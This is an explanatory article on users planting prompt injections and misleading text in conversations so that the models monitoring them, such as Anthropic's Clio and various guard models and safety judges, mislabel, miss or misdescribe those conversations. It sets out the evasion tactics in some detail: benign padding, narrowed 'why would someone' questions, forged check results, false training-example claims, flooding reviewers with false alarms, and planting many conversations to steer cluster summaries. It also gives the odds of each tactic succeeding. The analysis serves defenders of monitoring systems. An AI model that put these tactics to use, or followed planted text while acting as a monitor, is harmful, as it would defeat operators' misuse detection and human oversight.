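# Prompt injection by users against the models that monitor their conversations

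## What a monitoring model reads and how text can instruct it

Companies that offer AI assistants use language models, called monitoring models, to read the conversations they store. These models classify, summarize or count conversations, and the companies use the results to find misuse and learn what people want from the assistant. Users write much of the text that a monitoring model reads, so they can include instructions for it in their conversations. If the model follows those instructions as if its operator had written them, the user has carried out a prompt injection. A successful injection might keep a conversation from investigators, or cause the model to mislabel a whole group of conversations and distort the statistics based on that label.

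The monitoring system that outsiders know best is Anthropic's Clio. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, published Clio's design and most of its prompts in 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

### Why models do the reading

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. Even a company with enough readers would hesitate to use them, because users confide private and business matters to an assistant and some of the material distresses reviewers. Testing a model before release doesn't remove the need for monitoring, because testers look for problems they have already thought of, and Anthropic also wanted to notice problems nobody had anticipated.

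A model can read every conversation and pass on only a general description, at low cost. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Claude 3 Haiku, the small model that reads the conversations themselves, accounted for $45.00 of that. It is the lowest-priced model in the pipeline and the one most exposed to users' own words. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of attacks on a local copy of Clio, explains that the pipeline uses a small model for this step because it calls the model once per conversation, potentially millions of times.

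### One conversation on its way through Clio

In an invented conversation, Marta, who runs a small-town bakery called Lind's, pastes in a notice that the shop will close for a week in August. She asks Claude for a friendlier version, then a shorter one, and Claude writes both.

Clio starts from a random sample, which Anthropic draws either from conversations, giving each one the same chance, or from the assistant's replies, which favours long conversations. If the sample includes Marta's conversation, a program puts the transcript into a standard format and sends it through the following steps. The models listed are those used in 2024. Anthropic has since retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the current ones differ.

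| Stage | Model | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener (optional) | Claude 3 Haiku | The transcript and one yes-or-no question | The conversation, or nothing |
| Extractor | Claude 3 Haiku | The transcript and one question for each facet | A short answer, a language or a score |
| Embedding and clustering | A sentence transformer, then the k-means algorithm | One facet from each conversation | A cluster for each conversation |
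| Summarizer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 facets from the cluster and 50 from just outside it | A name and a two-sentence description |
| Hierarchy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cluster names and descriptions | Broader clusters with names of their own |
| Privacy auditor | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One cluster's name and description | A privacy score from 1 to 5 |

Suppose an analyst wants to study only small businesses. The screener receives Marta's whole conversation, followed by the analyst's question, and may answer only yes or no. Here it answers yes, so the conversation is kept. When Anthropic ran the screener before the 2024 US elections, the question was whether a conversation had anything to do with US politics or voting, which would have excluded Marta's. Later stages cannot recover a conversation that the screener has rejected.

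The extractor reads the same transcript again and answers fixed questions about it. Each answer is called a facet. Facets include the user's overall request, the language, and a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. A plain program handles facets that need no judgement, such as the number of turns. For the open questions, Anthropic instructs the extractor to answer in English in at most two sentences, to leave out personal information and proper nouns, to be specific about harmful topics, and to "assume neither good nor bad faith". Anthropic also writes the opening words of the answer, so the model only has to finish the sentence. Marta's facet would omit her name, the bakery and the town, and might read: "The user's overall request for the assistant is to make a small business's closure notice friendlier and shorter."

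The later models normally work from the extractor's paraphrase, and Marta's own words reach them only if the extractor copies them into a facet. The results therefore depend heavily on how well this small model does its job. Anthropic's reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Half of the conversations came from ordinary traffic and half had been flagged by Anthropic's safety tools. Errors usually occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. Tamkin and colleagues report no test with conversations written to deceive the extractor, so the 96% figure doesn't measure its accuracy against deliberate manipulation.

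Next comes a step without any judgement in words. A sentence transformer, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, gives each facet 768 coordinates, in such a way that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the points into *k* clusters. It looks for *k* centres that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

where xᵢ is the point for facet *i* and μⱼ is the centre of cluster *j*. In practice it assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. Every facet ends up somewhere, however badly it fits; Anthropic's reviewers found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Neither the transformer nor the algorithm follows instructions of any kind. A user can influence them only through what the facet means. Anthropic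 keeps its values of *k* secret all the same, because they would help an outsider work out how much coordinated activity could go by without forming a cluster of its own.

Marta's facet falls into a cluster with other requests for shop notices and customer announcements. The summarizer reads 50 facets drawn at random from the cluster and the 50 facets from other clusters that are nearest to its centre, then writes a description that distinguishes the first group from the second. It also writes a name of at most ten words, such as "Write customer notices for small businesses". If the cluster holds 1,000 conversations, the summarizer has a one in twenty chance of reading Marta's facet. The facet adds one to the cluster's size whatever the cluster is named.

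A large run produces thousands of clusters, too many to browse, so Claude sorts them into broader ones. It reads their names and descriptions in batches of about 40, proposes more general names, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a parent and then names the parent afresh from what it contains. With *L* levels in all, Anthropic chooses the number of clusters at each level so that the ratio from one level to the next stays the same:

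nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the ratio between adjacent levels is the square root of 10/1,000, or one tenth, so the middle level has 100 clusters. Anthropic asks the model at this step to slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, since a vague parent name could hide what an analyst is looking for.

The privacy auditor reads a cluster's name and description and scores how well they protect privacy, based on whether somebody could recognize a person or an organization. Clio discards clusters that score below 3. A cluster about customer notices for small businesses would get a 5. If the name "Lind's" had remained, the score would probably be 2, the score Anthropic's examples give to a description that names a shop. The auditor does not read the conversations, and an entirely wrong description can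 score 5 as long as it identifies no person or organization.

### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic runs Clio under two sets of rules. When Clio studies how people use Claude, it applies an aggregation threshold and discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The privacy auditor also reviews the clusters, and analysts see only the finished ones.

Safety runs use neither the threshold nor the audit. They are meant to find accounts that break the rules, so Anthropic can trace the results to individual accounts, and it restricts access to a small number of authorized staff. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic's help page for customers, describes this as "a different version of Clio". This version also covers some traffic from software developers, which the published research leaves out.

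Tamkin and colleagues describe a large Clio cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a Clio cluster alone.

A research run automatically drops a lone user's unusual conversations unless they fall into a larger cluster, so an attacker has to make them resemble other users' conversations or supply similar ones from many accounts. A safety run keeps a cluster even if it contains only one account, and an authorized reviewer can open the conversation and recognize the injected text. But the reviewer needs a reason to open it, and an attacker would mostly try not to provide one. The two kinds of run are also not fully separate, since Anthropic passes aggregate findings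 about misuse from research studies by outside institutions to its Safeguards team, according to its report on a pilot in which three such institutions used Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026).

### Systems with other designs

Clio analyzes many users at once. To monitor computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a desktop computer, Anthropic added a system that usually examines one user at a time. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described it in February 2025 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. They had click farms in mind. A request to press a button on a website could be a routine test or part of an advertising fraud, and only the pattern over many requests shows which.

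An interaction can contain images and hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models work with). A first model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, covering the user's intent, any real-world effects and details such as the language. A second model reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to typical interactions. If a human reviewer finds the report worrying, they read those interactions and a random sample before Anthropic warns or bans anyone.

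In Clio, the summarizer reads a user's facet alongside those of many other people. Here, a single user may have supplied every conversation behind the second model's input, which gives that user far more influence over the report. The reviewer's random sample offers some protection because it doesn't depend on what the model cited. Sumers and colleagues withheld the exact prompt to reduce the risk of attacks on the summarizer, so Anthropic knew about this problem by early 2025.

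In its published research, OpenAI gives its monitoring models much less room to write. Annamalai and colleagues describe a system in which a filter first removes personal information, five classifiers then choose from fixed lists of up to 333 labels, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The study drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Outside researchers have since used its 24 topic categories in a 2026 study with the same main title, which covers conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

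When the classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, injected text can make it pick the wrong one but can't put a sentence of the attacker's choosing into a report. A fixed list has no place for uses that nobody foresaw, so the 2026 study adds a second pipeline without labels, which revealed the uses peculiar to each country. Some of OpenAI's published work also goes beyond aggregates. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers ran classifiers over the conversations of heavy users of voice mode and matched the results with those users' survey answers using a user identifier.

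Annamalai and colleagues also discuss systems at Microsoft and Google. Microsoft's analysis of health conversations resembles Clio in that it scrubs the conversations, summarizes them with a language model, and groups them into named clusters. By their account, though, one language model does the grouping and the summarizing together. If so, text could also instruct a model at the grouping step, which in Clio is arithmetic. Google's ATLAS, which maps how people use its Gemini models in the economy, redacts personal information and then summarizes in two steps to assign categories. Annamalai and colleagues could not tell whether the summaries are free text or fixed labels. They did not try their attack on either system or on OpenAI's, but they report that none of the three companies discusses prompt injection in its privacy analysis.

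### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Annamalai and colleagues cite Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022) and Greshake and colleagues' *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) for the idea of prompt injection. The later paper is about indirect injection, in which someone leaves the injected text in a web page, email or other document that an application will fetch later. In a direct injection, the application's user types the text into it. Injection against a monitoring model is a mixture of the two, because the user types the text directly to the assistant and the monitoring model receives it afterwards as part of a record.

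People often confuse injection with jailbreaking, which means getting an assistant to break the rules its developer trained or told it to follow, for instance by answering a request it should refuse. A jailbreak targets the model the user is talking to, while injection against a monitoring model targets a second model and is meant to replace the task the operator set for it. Either can happen without the other. If the assistant refuses everything a user asks, the conversation still goes into the log, including any injected text. An injected line may also contain nothing harmful, in which case the assistant has no reason to refuse.

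### Why the model has no firm border between orders and material

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens and computes a probability for the next token from all the tokens before it:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

A monitoring model receives the operator's question and the user's transcript as one sequence of tokens. A well-built database program sends commands and customer data through separate channels, so a command typed into the name field is treated only as a name. A language model has no such separation. Developers mark parts of the input with tags and speaker labels, and they train models to give some parts more authority than others, but these markers are also tokens. The model learns in training to respect them, and that tendency can be strong, but nothing in the computation enforces it.

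The prompt for Clio's extractor contains the full transcript followed by a question, an order that has some value as a defence. The model has to work out from context that it should describe the transcript and answer the question. The summarizer has the same task, with facets in place of transcripts. Annamalai and colleagues showed that this can fail by getting instructions past both the extractor and the summarizer in their local copy of Clio. They worded the planted text differently for each family of models, which is consistent with models separating text from instructions by a learned habit that varies with training. It also means that the failure rate for one model is a poor guide to the rate for another.

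Separating instructions to follow from text to analyze is harder with assistant conversations than with, say, news articles, because a transcript is full of genuine instructions. "Make this friendlier" is an order, and the extractor must report it without carrying it out. A filter that removed every imperative sentence from Marta's conversation would remove what Anthropic wants to know. Researchers who build classifiers for transcripts try to keep the model from following such orders. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of public chat logs, the prompt for deciding whether a message is about work ends with a warning not to perform any instructions or run any code in the transcript. The model receives that warning in the same sequence of tokens as the transcript.

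### A third party who sees no result

An assistant is supposed to do what its user asks, within limits, so it has to judge which instructions to follow. The monitoring model works for the company, and the user is a third party with no authority over it, so it should follow none of the user's instructions. This rule is simpler in principle, but Anthropic uses general Claude models for both jobs, and the monitoring model has the same training that makes the assistant helpful to whoever writes to it.

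The assistant and the extractor also read the same text with different tasks. The assistant replies first, and the extractor reads that reply too. If Marta wrote a line meant for the monitoring model, Claude might answer it, ask what she meant or remark that it looks odd. Annamalai and colleagues allowed for this by adding a short request to keep the assistant's reply trivial, so that the extractor would attend only to the planted text. To reach the summarizer, an attacker also needs text that still works after the extractor paraphrases it.

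An attacker who writes for a monitoring model normally gets no feedback, whereas someone who tries to jailbreak an assistant sees the reply within seconds and can adjust the wording and try again. The attacker doesn't know whether the conversation was sampled, what question the analyst asked, or which model answered it, and never sees the resulting facet. A warning or a ban would provide some feedback, but it would come late and reveal little about what each stage did.

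An attacker can get some feedback on an injection. Anthropic has published Clio's prompts, so anyone can build a copy and test injections on it. Annamalai and colleagues did this, using public chat logs as the background traffic. Anthropic also released the aggregate data from the three studies in its 2026 pilot, so a person who had planted conversations in that traffic could look for traces of them. The results of safety runs stay with a few employees, so an attacker can't check them this way.

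Operators of research runs also have a limited view of the data. In the pilot, outside researchers wrote a question, Claude answered it for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the final categories and their percentages. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. An error a user caused on purpose would be at least as hard to catch.

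### Instructing and misleading

Suppose Marta ends her conversation with a line asking any program that might later catalogue it to file it under gardening. If the extractor then writes a facet about gardening, this is prompt injection in the strict sense, because the model followed an instruction in the text it was supposed to describe.

Now suppose she leaves that line out and tells Claude that the bakery is imaginary and the notice is an exercise for a class. The extractor follows only its operator's instructions and reports a request to write a practice notice for a course. The facet is wrong because the evidence was false. A classifier that separates work, coursework and personal use, like one of those in *How People Use ChatGPT*, would label the shopkeeper's request as coursework. Text of this kind misleads the model without giving it any instructions.

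The two cases call for different remedies. A model that kept instructions and data perfectly apart would be immune to the first Marta but would still be misled by the second. The first is also easier to detect, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to address a cataloguing program. A software developer who pastes in a prompt for her own classifier may do it by accident, though, and the extractor could follow that prompt without anyone having attacked it. Real students often ask for help with made-up notices, and a false student looks just like them. Tamkin and colleagues make a similar distinction. They list possible adversarial actions among Clio's operational limits, which they think better models and prompts could ease. They list users whose real intent differs from the one presented to the assistant among its fundamental limits, which are inherent in the design.

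## Changing the verdict on a single conversation

Some stages of a monitoring pipeline reduce a whole transcript to one word or one number, and a user with something to hide has a reason to influence that result. The output is too short for an attacker to plant a sentence in it, but also too short for the model to mention that the conversation contained something odd.

### Stages that end in a label

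Clio's screener has the least room to reason before it answers. In the prompt that Tamkin and colleagues published, Anthropic starts the model's reply, as it does for the extractor, so the model's next word is the yes or no and it cannot first write down what it noticed. The question for the 2024 elections covered conversations related to US politics "even if only loosely", and that wording favours keeping doubtful cases.

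The concern score runs from 1 to 5. A friendly chat about favourite books scores 1, and Marta's closure notice presumably does too. A heated but civil political debate scores 2, a controversial topic that could escalate 3, possible self-harm 4, and an explicit threat of violence 5. Anthropic's reviewers rated the same 200 conversations they had used to check the summaries, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with Claude's. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings, and a value of 1 means that both put the conversations in the same order. A constant bias doesn't affect it, so a model that rated every conversation one point too low could still have a coefficient of 1.

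Anthropic uses the score to compare clusters. In a cluster of 100 conversations, lowering one score from 5 to 1 reduces the average by only 0.04. The same change matters far more if an analyst selects individual conversations by score, or if one account supplied most of the cluster.

Other companies use guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of safety classifiers, describes Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Google's ShieldGemma as models that generate a label from a defined list of harms. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the operator writes and supplies with the text. Their training may make guard models harder for users to instruct, but they still process the user's words and their own task as one text.

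A policy supplied at the last moment may also have less influence than the operator expects. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general and specialised models as safety judges. The models could learn from new information, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they had learned in training. This makes them harder to fool with a false excuse, but also less likely to follow an operator's unusual rule.

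### What each error costs

In a hypothetical service with 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 break the rules, a monitor that detects 90% of violations catches 900 and misses 100. If it also flags 1% of the harmless conversations, it raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can correct it. Nobody sees a missed violation unless something else draws attention to it. In a Clio safety run, a conversation with a falsely low concern score still has a facet and a place in a cluster, where an analyst may come across it. A conversation that the screener rejects has neither, and it doesn't count towards the total. If the screener passes a share *s* of the violations and the next stage detects a share *d* of those, the pipeline detects *s × d*. If *s* is 95% and *d* is 90%, it detects 855 of every 1,000 violations.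 An attacker only has to bring one of the two shares close to zero, and will choose whichever is easier.

Safety classifiers miss some violations even when users don't attempt prompt injection. When Anthropic compared its ordinary safety classifiers with the concern scores, it found that they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also flagged harmless material, including advice on CVs, programming questions close to network security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

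Tamkin and colleagues write that "potential adversarial actions could allow harmful behavior to escape undetected by Clio", and that Clio therefore cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. They do not estimate how often this happens.

### Judges of test answers

Most research on changing a model's verdict studies judges, which are models that developers use to grade other models' answers, rather than monitors. In 2024 Raina, Liusie and Gales found that adding short phrases to an answer inflates its grade, and Shi and colleagues used an optimization procedure to write text that makes a judge prefer the attacker's answer. Li, Huang and colleagues describe this work in *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026).

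Later studies reported high success rates. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) gives a maximum of 73.8%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way because each condition had 50 prompts. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, ran 15 attacks against a range of judges. They had a weak model write deliberately poor answers, checked by hand that they were poor, and then added text to them. On translation tasks, their strongest attack, which combines several simple tricks in a fixed template, succeeded 94.55% of the time when the judge graded one answer alone. When the judge chose between the poor answer and a good reference answer, it failed to prefer the good one 51.06% of the time.

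Li, Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the grade rose more than the answer's quality did, even if the grade only went from 3 to 4 out of 10. Their 94.55% success rate is therefore not the chance of fooling a monitor, since a violator gains nothing from a slightly milder score that still leads to a review.

The subject matter also differs. The faults in a poor translation are spread throughout the text, and a judge has to weigh fluency against accuracy, whereas a request for a weapon remains visible whatever text surrounds it. Li, Xu and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the bad answer won 74.0% of comparisons on summarizing code and 69.6% on summarizing text, but only about 30% on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. A screener's question about whether a conversation concerns US politics has a fairly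 definite answer. Assigning a concern score is more like grading a summary, so the score is probably easier to shift.

Several of the 15 attacks need a judge's scores or probabilities to improve, and an attacker gets no such feedback from a live monitoring pipeline. This gives less protection than it seems to, because the most successful attack doesn't need feedback. The studies of test answers show that text in the judged material can change a verdict, and that how often it does depends heavily on the task and the model. Tests of safety judgements are a better guide to the rate for conversations.

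### What moves a safety verdict

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 answers from AI assistants, half of them harmful, and altered the answers without removing the harm. Inserting a request to label the answer safe had little effect. It raised no judge's miss rate by more than two percentage points, or one of the 50 harmful answers.

Harmless padding had a much larger effect. With a long benign answer added after the original one, WildGuard, the judge with the best record on unaltered answers, went from missing one harmful answer in 50 to missing all 50. The miss rate of a classifier from the HarmBench project rose from 12% to 24%, and to 94% with much longer padding. ShieldGemma's miss rate fell from 50% to 28%, but it rose to 90% when benign text also came before the harmful part. Retelling the answers as stories raised the HarmBench classifier's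 miss rate by 24 percentage points, although human readers rated the stories just as harmful as the originals.

In that experiment, the additions were in the assistant's answer. A user can produce something similar by asking for several harmless things in the same conversation, as many people already do. Clio's extractor made most of its mistakes on such conversations, though it tended to keep the harmful requests.

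Newer general models seem less affected by length. Li, Huang and colleagues compared eight systems in October 2026, sending each the same added text. They tested six of the systems by burying harmful requests in 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of benign text, and these systems missed at most 5% of the requests they had flagged before. The researchers call the result inconclusive because the requests they had meant to be borderline were not.

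Their other results depend heavily on what the added text does. Five of the six systems are general models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three from the GLM family. The sixth is TypeSafe AI's Jev, which writes no text and returns a probability for each answer the operator has defined in advance. The table gives the share of previously flagged items that each system let through after the text was added.

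| System | Order to ignore its question (harmful requests) | Request narrowed to a general explanation (harmful requests) | Forged results of earlier checks (phishing emails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 56% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 54% | 28% |
| GLM models | 0% | 15–28% | 8–11% |
| Jev | 0% | 9% | 29% |

The order to the judge fails in every case. The attack in the middle column keeps the harmful request and, instead of an order, adds a sentence that asks only why someone might do such a thing, supposedly for teaching material. Li, Huang and colleagues tested the teaching purpose and the narrower question separately and found that, on the general models, only the question had any effect.

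The models may have been right to let these messages through, since explaining why people commit a crime does little harm. Li, Huang and colleagues did not record what an assistant would have written in reply, so they can't say how many of these passes were failures. A monitoring model has an advantage because the transcript shows whether the assistant gave only reasons or also a method.

The forged results had no effect on Jev when it judged harmful requests, and they got at most 9% of those requests past the general models. But they worked on every system when the task was to spot phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. Fields that stated a verdict on the email worked, while those that only claimed an administrator's approval had little effect. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge resists better when it can check for one definite thing than when it must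 weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together. Their evidence is a single collection of English emails. If the explanation holds more widely, a monitor looking for scams or coordinated abuse is more vulnerable to forged results than one looking for recipes for explosives.

The largest effect in the study came from one false sentence saying that an email was a training example. It made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had flagged. The general models missed between 0 and 28% of what they had flagged, and Jev missed none. Misleading content did change Jev's decisions in *JevAdvBench*, another 2026 study that Li, Huang and colleagues cite, where an unverified opinion without any command changed 12.1% of them.

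Small effects need some caution, because judge models sometimes give different verdicts on the same input. Li, Huang and colleagues sent every system the same unaltered requests again, and the general models' decisions differed 4.8 to 8.6% of the time, against 1% for Jev. They report a small but real effect from claiming to be a researcher, which got 6% of harmful requests past GPT-6 Astra. But 7.5% of Astra's decisions had changed with no attack, so the 6% may be mostly noise.

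### Guard models on unfamiliar requests

Guard models often do well on published test sets and badly on other prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections and only 33.8% on the 145 prompts written for the study. The gap between public and new prompts was 6.5 points for one of IBM's Granite Guardian models.

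Young suspects that the models had seen the public prompts in training. That may be true, but the new prompts were also different in kind. More than half of them presented a harmful request as research or ordinary business, so the drop could equally have happened because such framing works. Either explanation is a problem for operators, because violators who invent cover stories won't take them from a public test set. The numbers come from one author, and several of the new categories contain only ten prompts.

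Instead of returning a label, two of the ten models sometimes produced the harmful content that the prompt asked for. They followed the request they were supposed to classify. This amounts to accidental prompt injection, because the user wrote the request for an assistant and wasn't thinking of a guard model. The failure is easy to detect, since a program that expects "safe" or "unsafe" can reject any other output.

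Young's ten models also differed widely in how they balanced misses against false alarms. The Llama Guard models accepted 97 to 99% of harmless prompts but detected only 4.5 to 21.8% of harmful ones. A company that judged them only by complaints from honest users would think they worked well, because they rarely flag harmless prompts.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, by researchers at the French AI safety organization CeSIA, examines whether specialised products for screening what users write are worth having. In January and February 2025, the researchers tested several of these products, along with general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which they simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The test set had 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreaking techniques. The general models did better than the specialised products. Some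 products detected none of the plainly worded requests in very dangerous categories, and LLM Guard, which coped well with sophisticated disguises, detected no requests in base64, a standard way of encoding text.

One objection is that the comparison included products with a narrower purpose. Meta built Prompt Guard to recognise injections and jailbreaks, so it wouldn't necessarily be expected to flag a plain question about explosives. The CeSIA researchers reply that a filter in real use faces every kind of misuse. They also gave half the weight of their overall score to false alarms on plain harmless prompts, and excluded harmless prompts wrapped in jailbreaks from the score.

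General models cost more, and a reader of the post pointed out that having a model check its own traffic roughly doubles the computing bill. Clio's screener and extractor run on a small model, whereas the CeSIA result concerns large ones. General models still led when Li, Huang and colleagues tested without any attack, but by varying margins. Llama Guard 3 recognised 52% of phishing emails, GPT-6 Astra 64% and the GLM models 77 to 81%.

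Attacks on the assistant can also confuse the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that assistants gave under jailbreak attacks. The judges' accuracy was often close to chance. However, the researchers collected labels only for answers that another automatic judge had called harmful, and people agreed with that judge on only 1,437 of them. The sample therefore leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, so "close to chance" applies only to the harder cases. The low agreement also suggests that a monitor will raise many false alarms over failed jailbreak attempts.

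### Why added text can give its author away

An attempt to influence the monitor is itself evidence of a violation. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 violators in the invented service add text addressed to the monitoring model, and that one honest conversation in 10,000 contains something similar, perhaps because a developer pasted in a prompt. Such text then appears in 200 violating conversations and about 100 honest ones. Its presence raises the chance that a conversation is a violation from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 3.

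Some models react as if they had learned this. When Li, Huang and colleagues added a fake system message to harmful requests, the probability of a jailbreak that Jev assigned rose by 0.15. The sentence about a training example, which had made Llama Guard 3 miss phishing, raised Prompt Guard 2's detection rate from 66% to 100% when they used it in a test of injection detection. They attribute the difference to training, since a model that has seen many injections treats a remark about the input as a sign of one.

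How often must the operator notice the added text before the attempt stops being worthwhile? In the invented service, the monitor normally catches 900 violations. Suppose the added text halves the chance of detection for the 200 who use it, from 90% to 45%. Suppose also that the operator checks for the text itself, and that this check works independently of the verdict on the rest of the conversation.

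| Added text | Caught among the 200 | Caught among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 900 |
| Present, never noticed | 90 | 810 |
| Present, noticed 60% of the time | 156 | 876 |
| Present, noticed 82% of the time | about 180 | about 900 |

The third row follows because a user now escapes only if both checks fail, which happens with probability 0.55 × 0.40, or 22%. In general, if *d* is the detection rate without the text, *e* the rate with it and *q* the chance that the text is noticed, the attempt pays as long as

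q < (d − e) / (1 − e)

If a monitor catches 90% of violations without an injection and 45% with one, injecting text helps the violator as long as a separate check detects that text less than about 82% of the time (0.45/0.55). With a check that detects it 60% of the time, the violator has a 22% chance of escape, compared with 10% without the injection.

The limit falls quickly when the text has little effect. GPT-6 Astra flagged 79% of harmful requests, and a claim to be a researcher got 6% of those through. That claim stops helping the user once the operator notices it 18% of the time. The sentence that narrowed the request got 56% through, which raises the limit to 68%. But that sentence looks like something a teacher would write, so an operator can't treat it as suspicious without also flagging teachers. Misleading content is therefore more effective and less likely to be discovered.

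Assuming that the two checks are independent is optimistic. If one model makes both, a text that persuades it the conversation is harmless may also persuade it that nothing is trying to influence it. In the worst case, the people caught by the two checks overlap as much as possible. Noticing the text 60% of the time then brings the total to 840 instead of 876, and the attempt benefits the user as long as the operator notices it less than 90% of the time.

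The calculation also leaves out some disadvantages for the attacker. A user who breaks a rule may claim to have misunderstood it, but that claim is harder to make for someone who also wrote a message to the monitor. If the 200 copied their text from the same place, staff who find one copy can search the logs for the others.

It is unclear whether an operator can reach 82%. When Li, Huang and colleagues asked the six systems whether a tool's output contained an instruction to the assistant, the systems detected 95 to 98% of the instructions and raised no false alarms on 100 clean cases. Detection is harder in conversations, which are full of legitimate instructions, and 100 clean cases are too few to give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate across a million conversations. If detectors of injected text wrongly flagged one honest conversation in 1,000, reviewers would have to read 999 more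 conversations to recover 66 violations and raise the number caught from 810 to 876.

The operator also has to ask the monitoring model whether a conversation contains an injection. None of the screener and facet questions that Tamkin and colleagues list concerns text aimed at the monitoring model. A screener that detects an injection but may answer only whether the conversation is about politics cannot report it. The concern score could rise in response, though none of the five examples on its scale mentions anything similar.

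### Provoking false alarms on purpose

An attacker who cannot hide a violation can instead try to get harmless conversations flagged, so that the violation is harder to find among them. Li, Huang and colleagues tested a mild version, in which a harmless request comes with an assurance that it may sound alarming but is legitimate. The three GLM models stopped 9 to 12% of the harmless requests without the assurance and 19 to 31% with it. The change for Jev and the GPT models was no larger than their normal variation. Honest users write such assurances too, and presumably some of them have harmless requests stopped as a result.

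False alarms can be easier to trigger in specialised products. The CeSIA researchers found that most of those they tested flagged anything presented as a jailbreak, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

In the invented service, reviewers face 10,890 flags, 900 of them justified. If they have time to review 1,000 and choose at random, they will find about 83 violations. An attacker who plants 10,000 harmless conversations that the monitor flags cuts this to about 43, without changing the verdict on any violation. This takes a lot of work, because attackers can't add text to other people's conversations and must have all 10,000 conversations themselves. Clustering also reveals patterns such as many similar conversations from a few accounts, and reviewers who group flags by account could dismiss most of them together.

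Anthropic's rule against automatic action on Clio clusters limits how much a flood of false alarms can harm innocent users, but it makes reviewers' time the scarce resource. An operator could reduce the false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more real violations, which would help the attacker. The CeSIA researchers think some companies may already accept this tradeoff to avoid blocking honest customers.

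## Changing a cluster's name and description

A cluster's name and description represent hundreds or thousands of conversations, while a screener's answer affects only one. In a research run, the name and description are also nearly everything an analyst sees. Because they are free text, they could in principle contain a sentence an attacker wrote. To insert one, the attacker has to influence two language models in a row, with a clustering algorithm and a random draw in between.

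### The chain of probabilities

Suppose that Clio has already drawn the attacker's conversation for analysis. Text planted in it changes the cluster's description only if four things happen:

- E: the extractor carries the text, or its effect, into a facet.
- C: the facet lands in the cluster the attacker has in mind.
- S: the random sample of 50 facets includes it.
- O: the summarizer does what the text asks.

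The chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone the attacker's way (the vertical bar means "given"):

P = P(E) × P(C | E) × P(S | E, C) × P(O | E, C, S)

In an invented example, the four values are 40%, 50%, 5% and 30%, and their product is 0.3%. The smallest is the 5% chance that a single facet in a cluster of 1,000 is sampled. Planting more conversations raises that chance. If the attacker plants 250 and their outcomes are independent, about 50 reach the cluster and make up 5% of it. The sample then includes at least one of them 92% of the time, and the overall chance rises to 0.92 × 0.30, or 28%.

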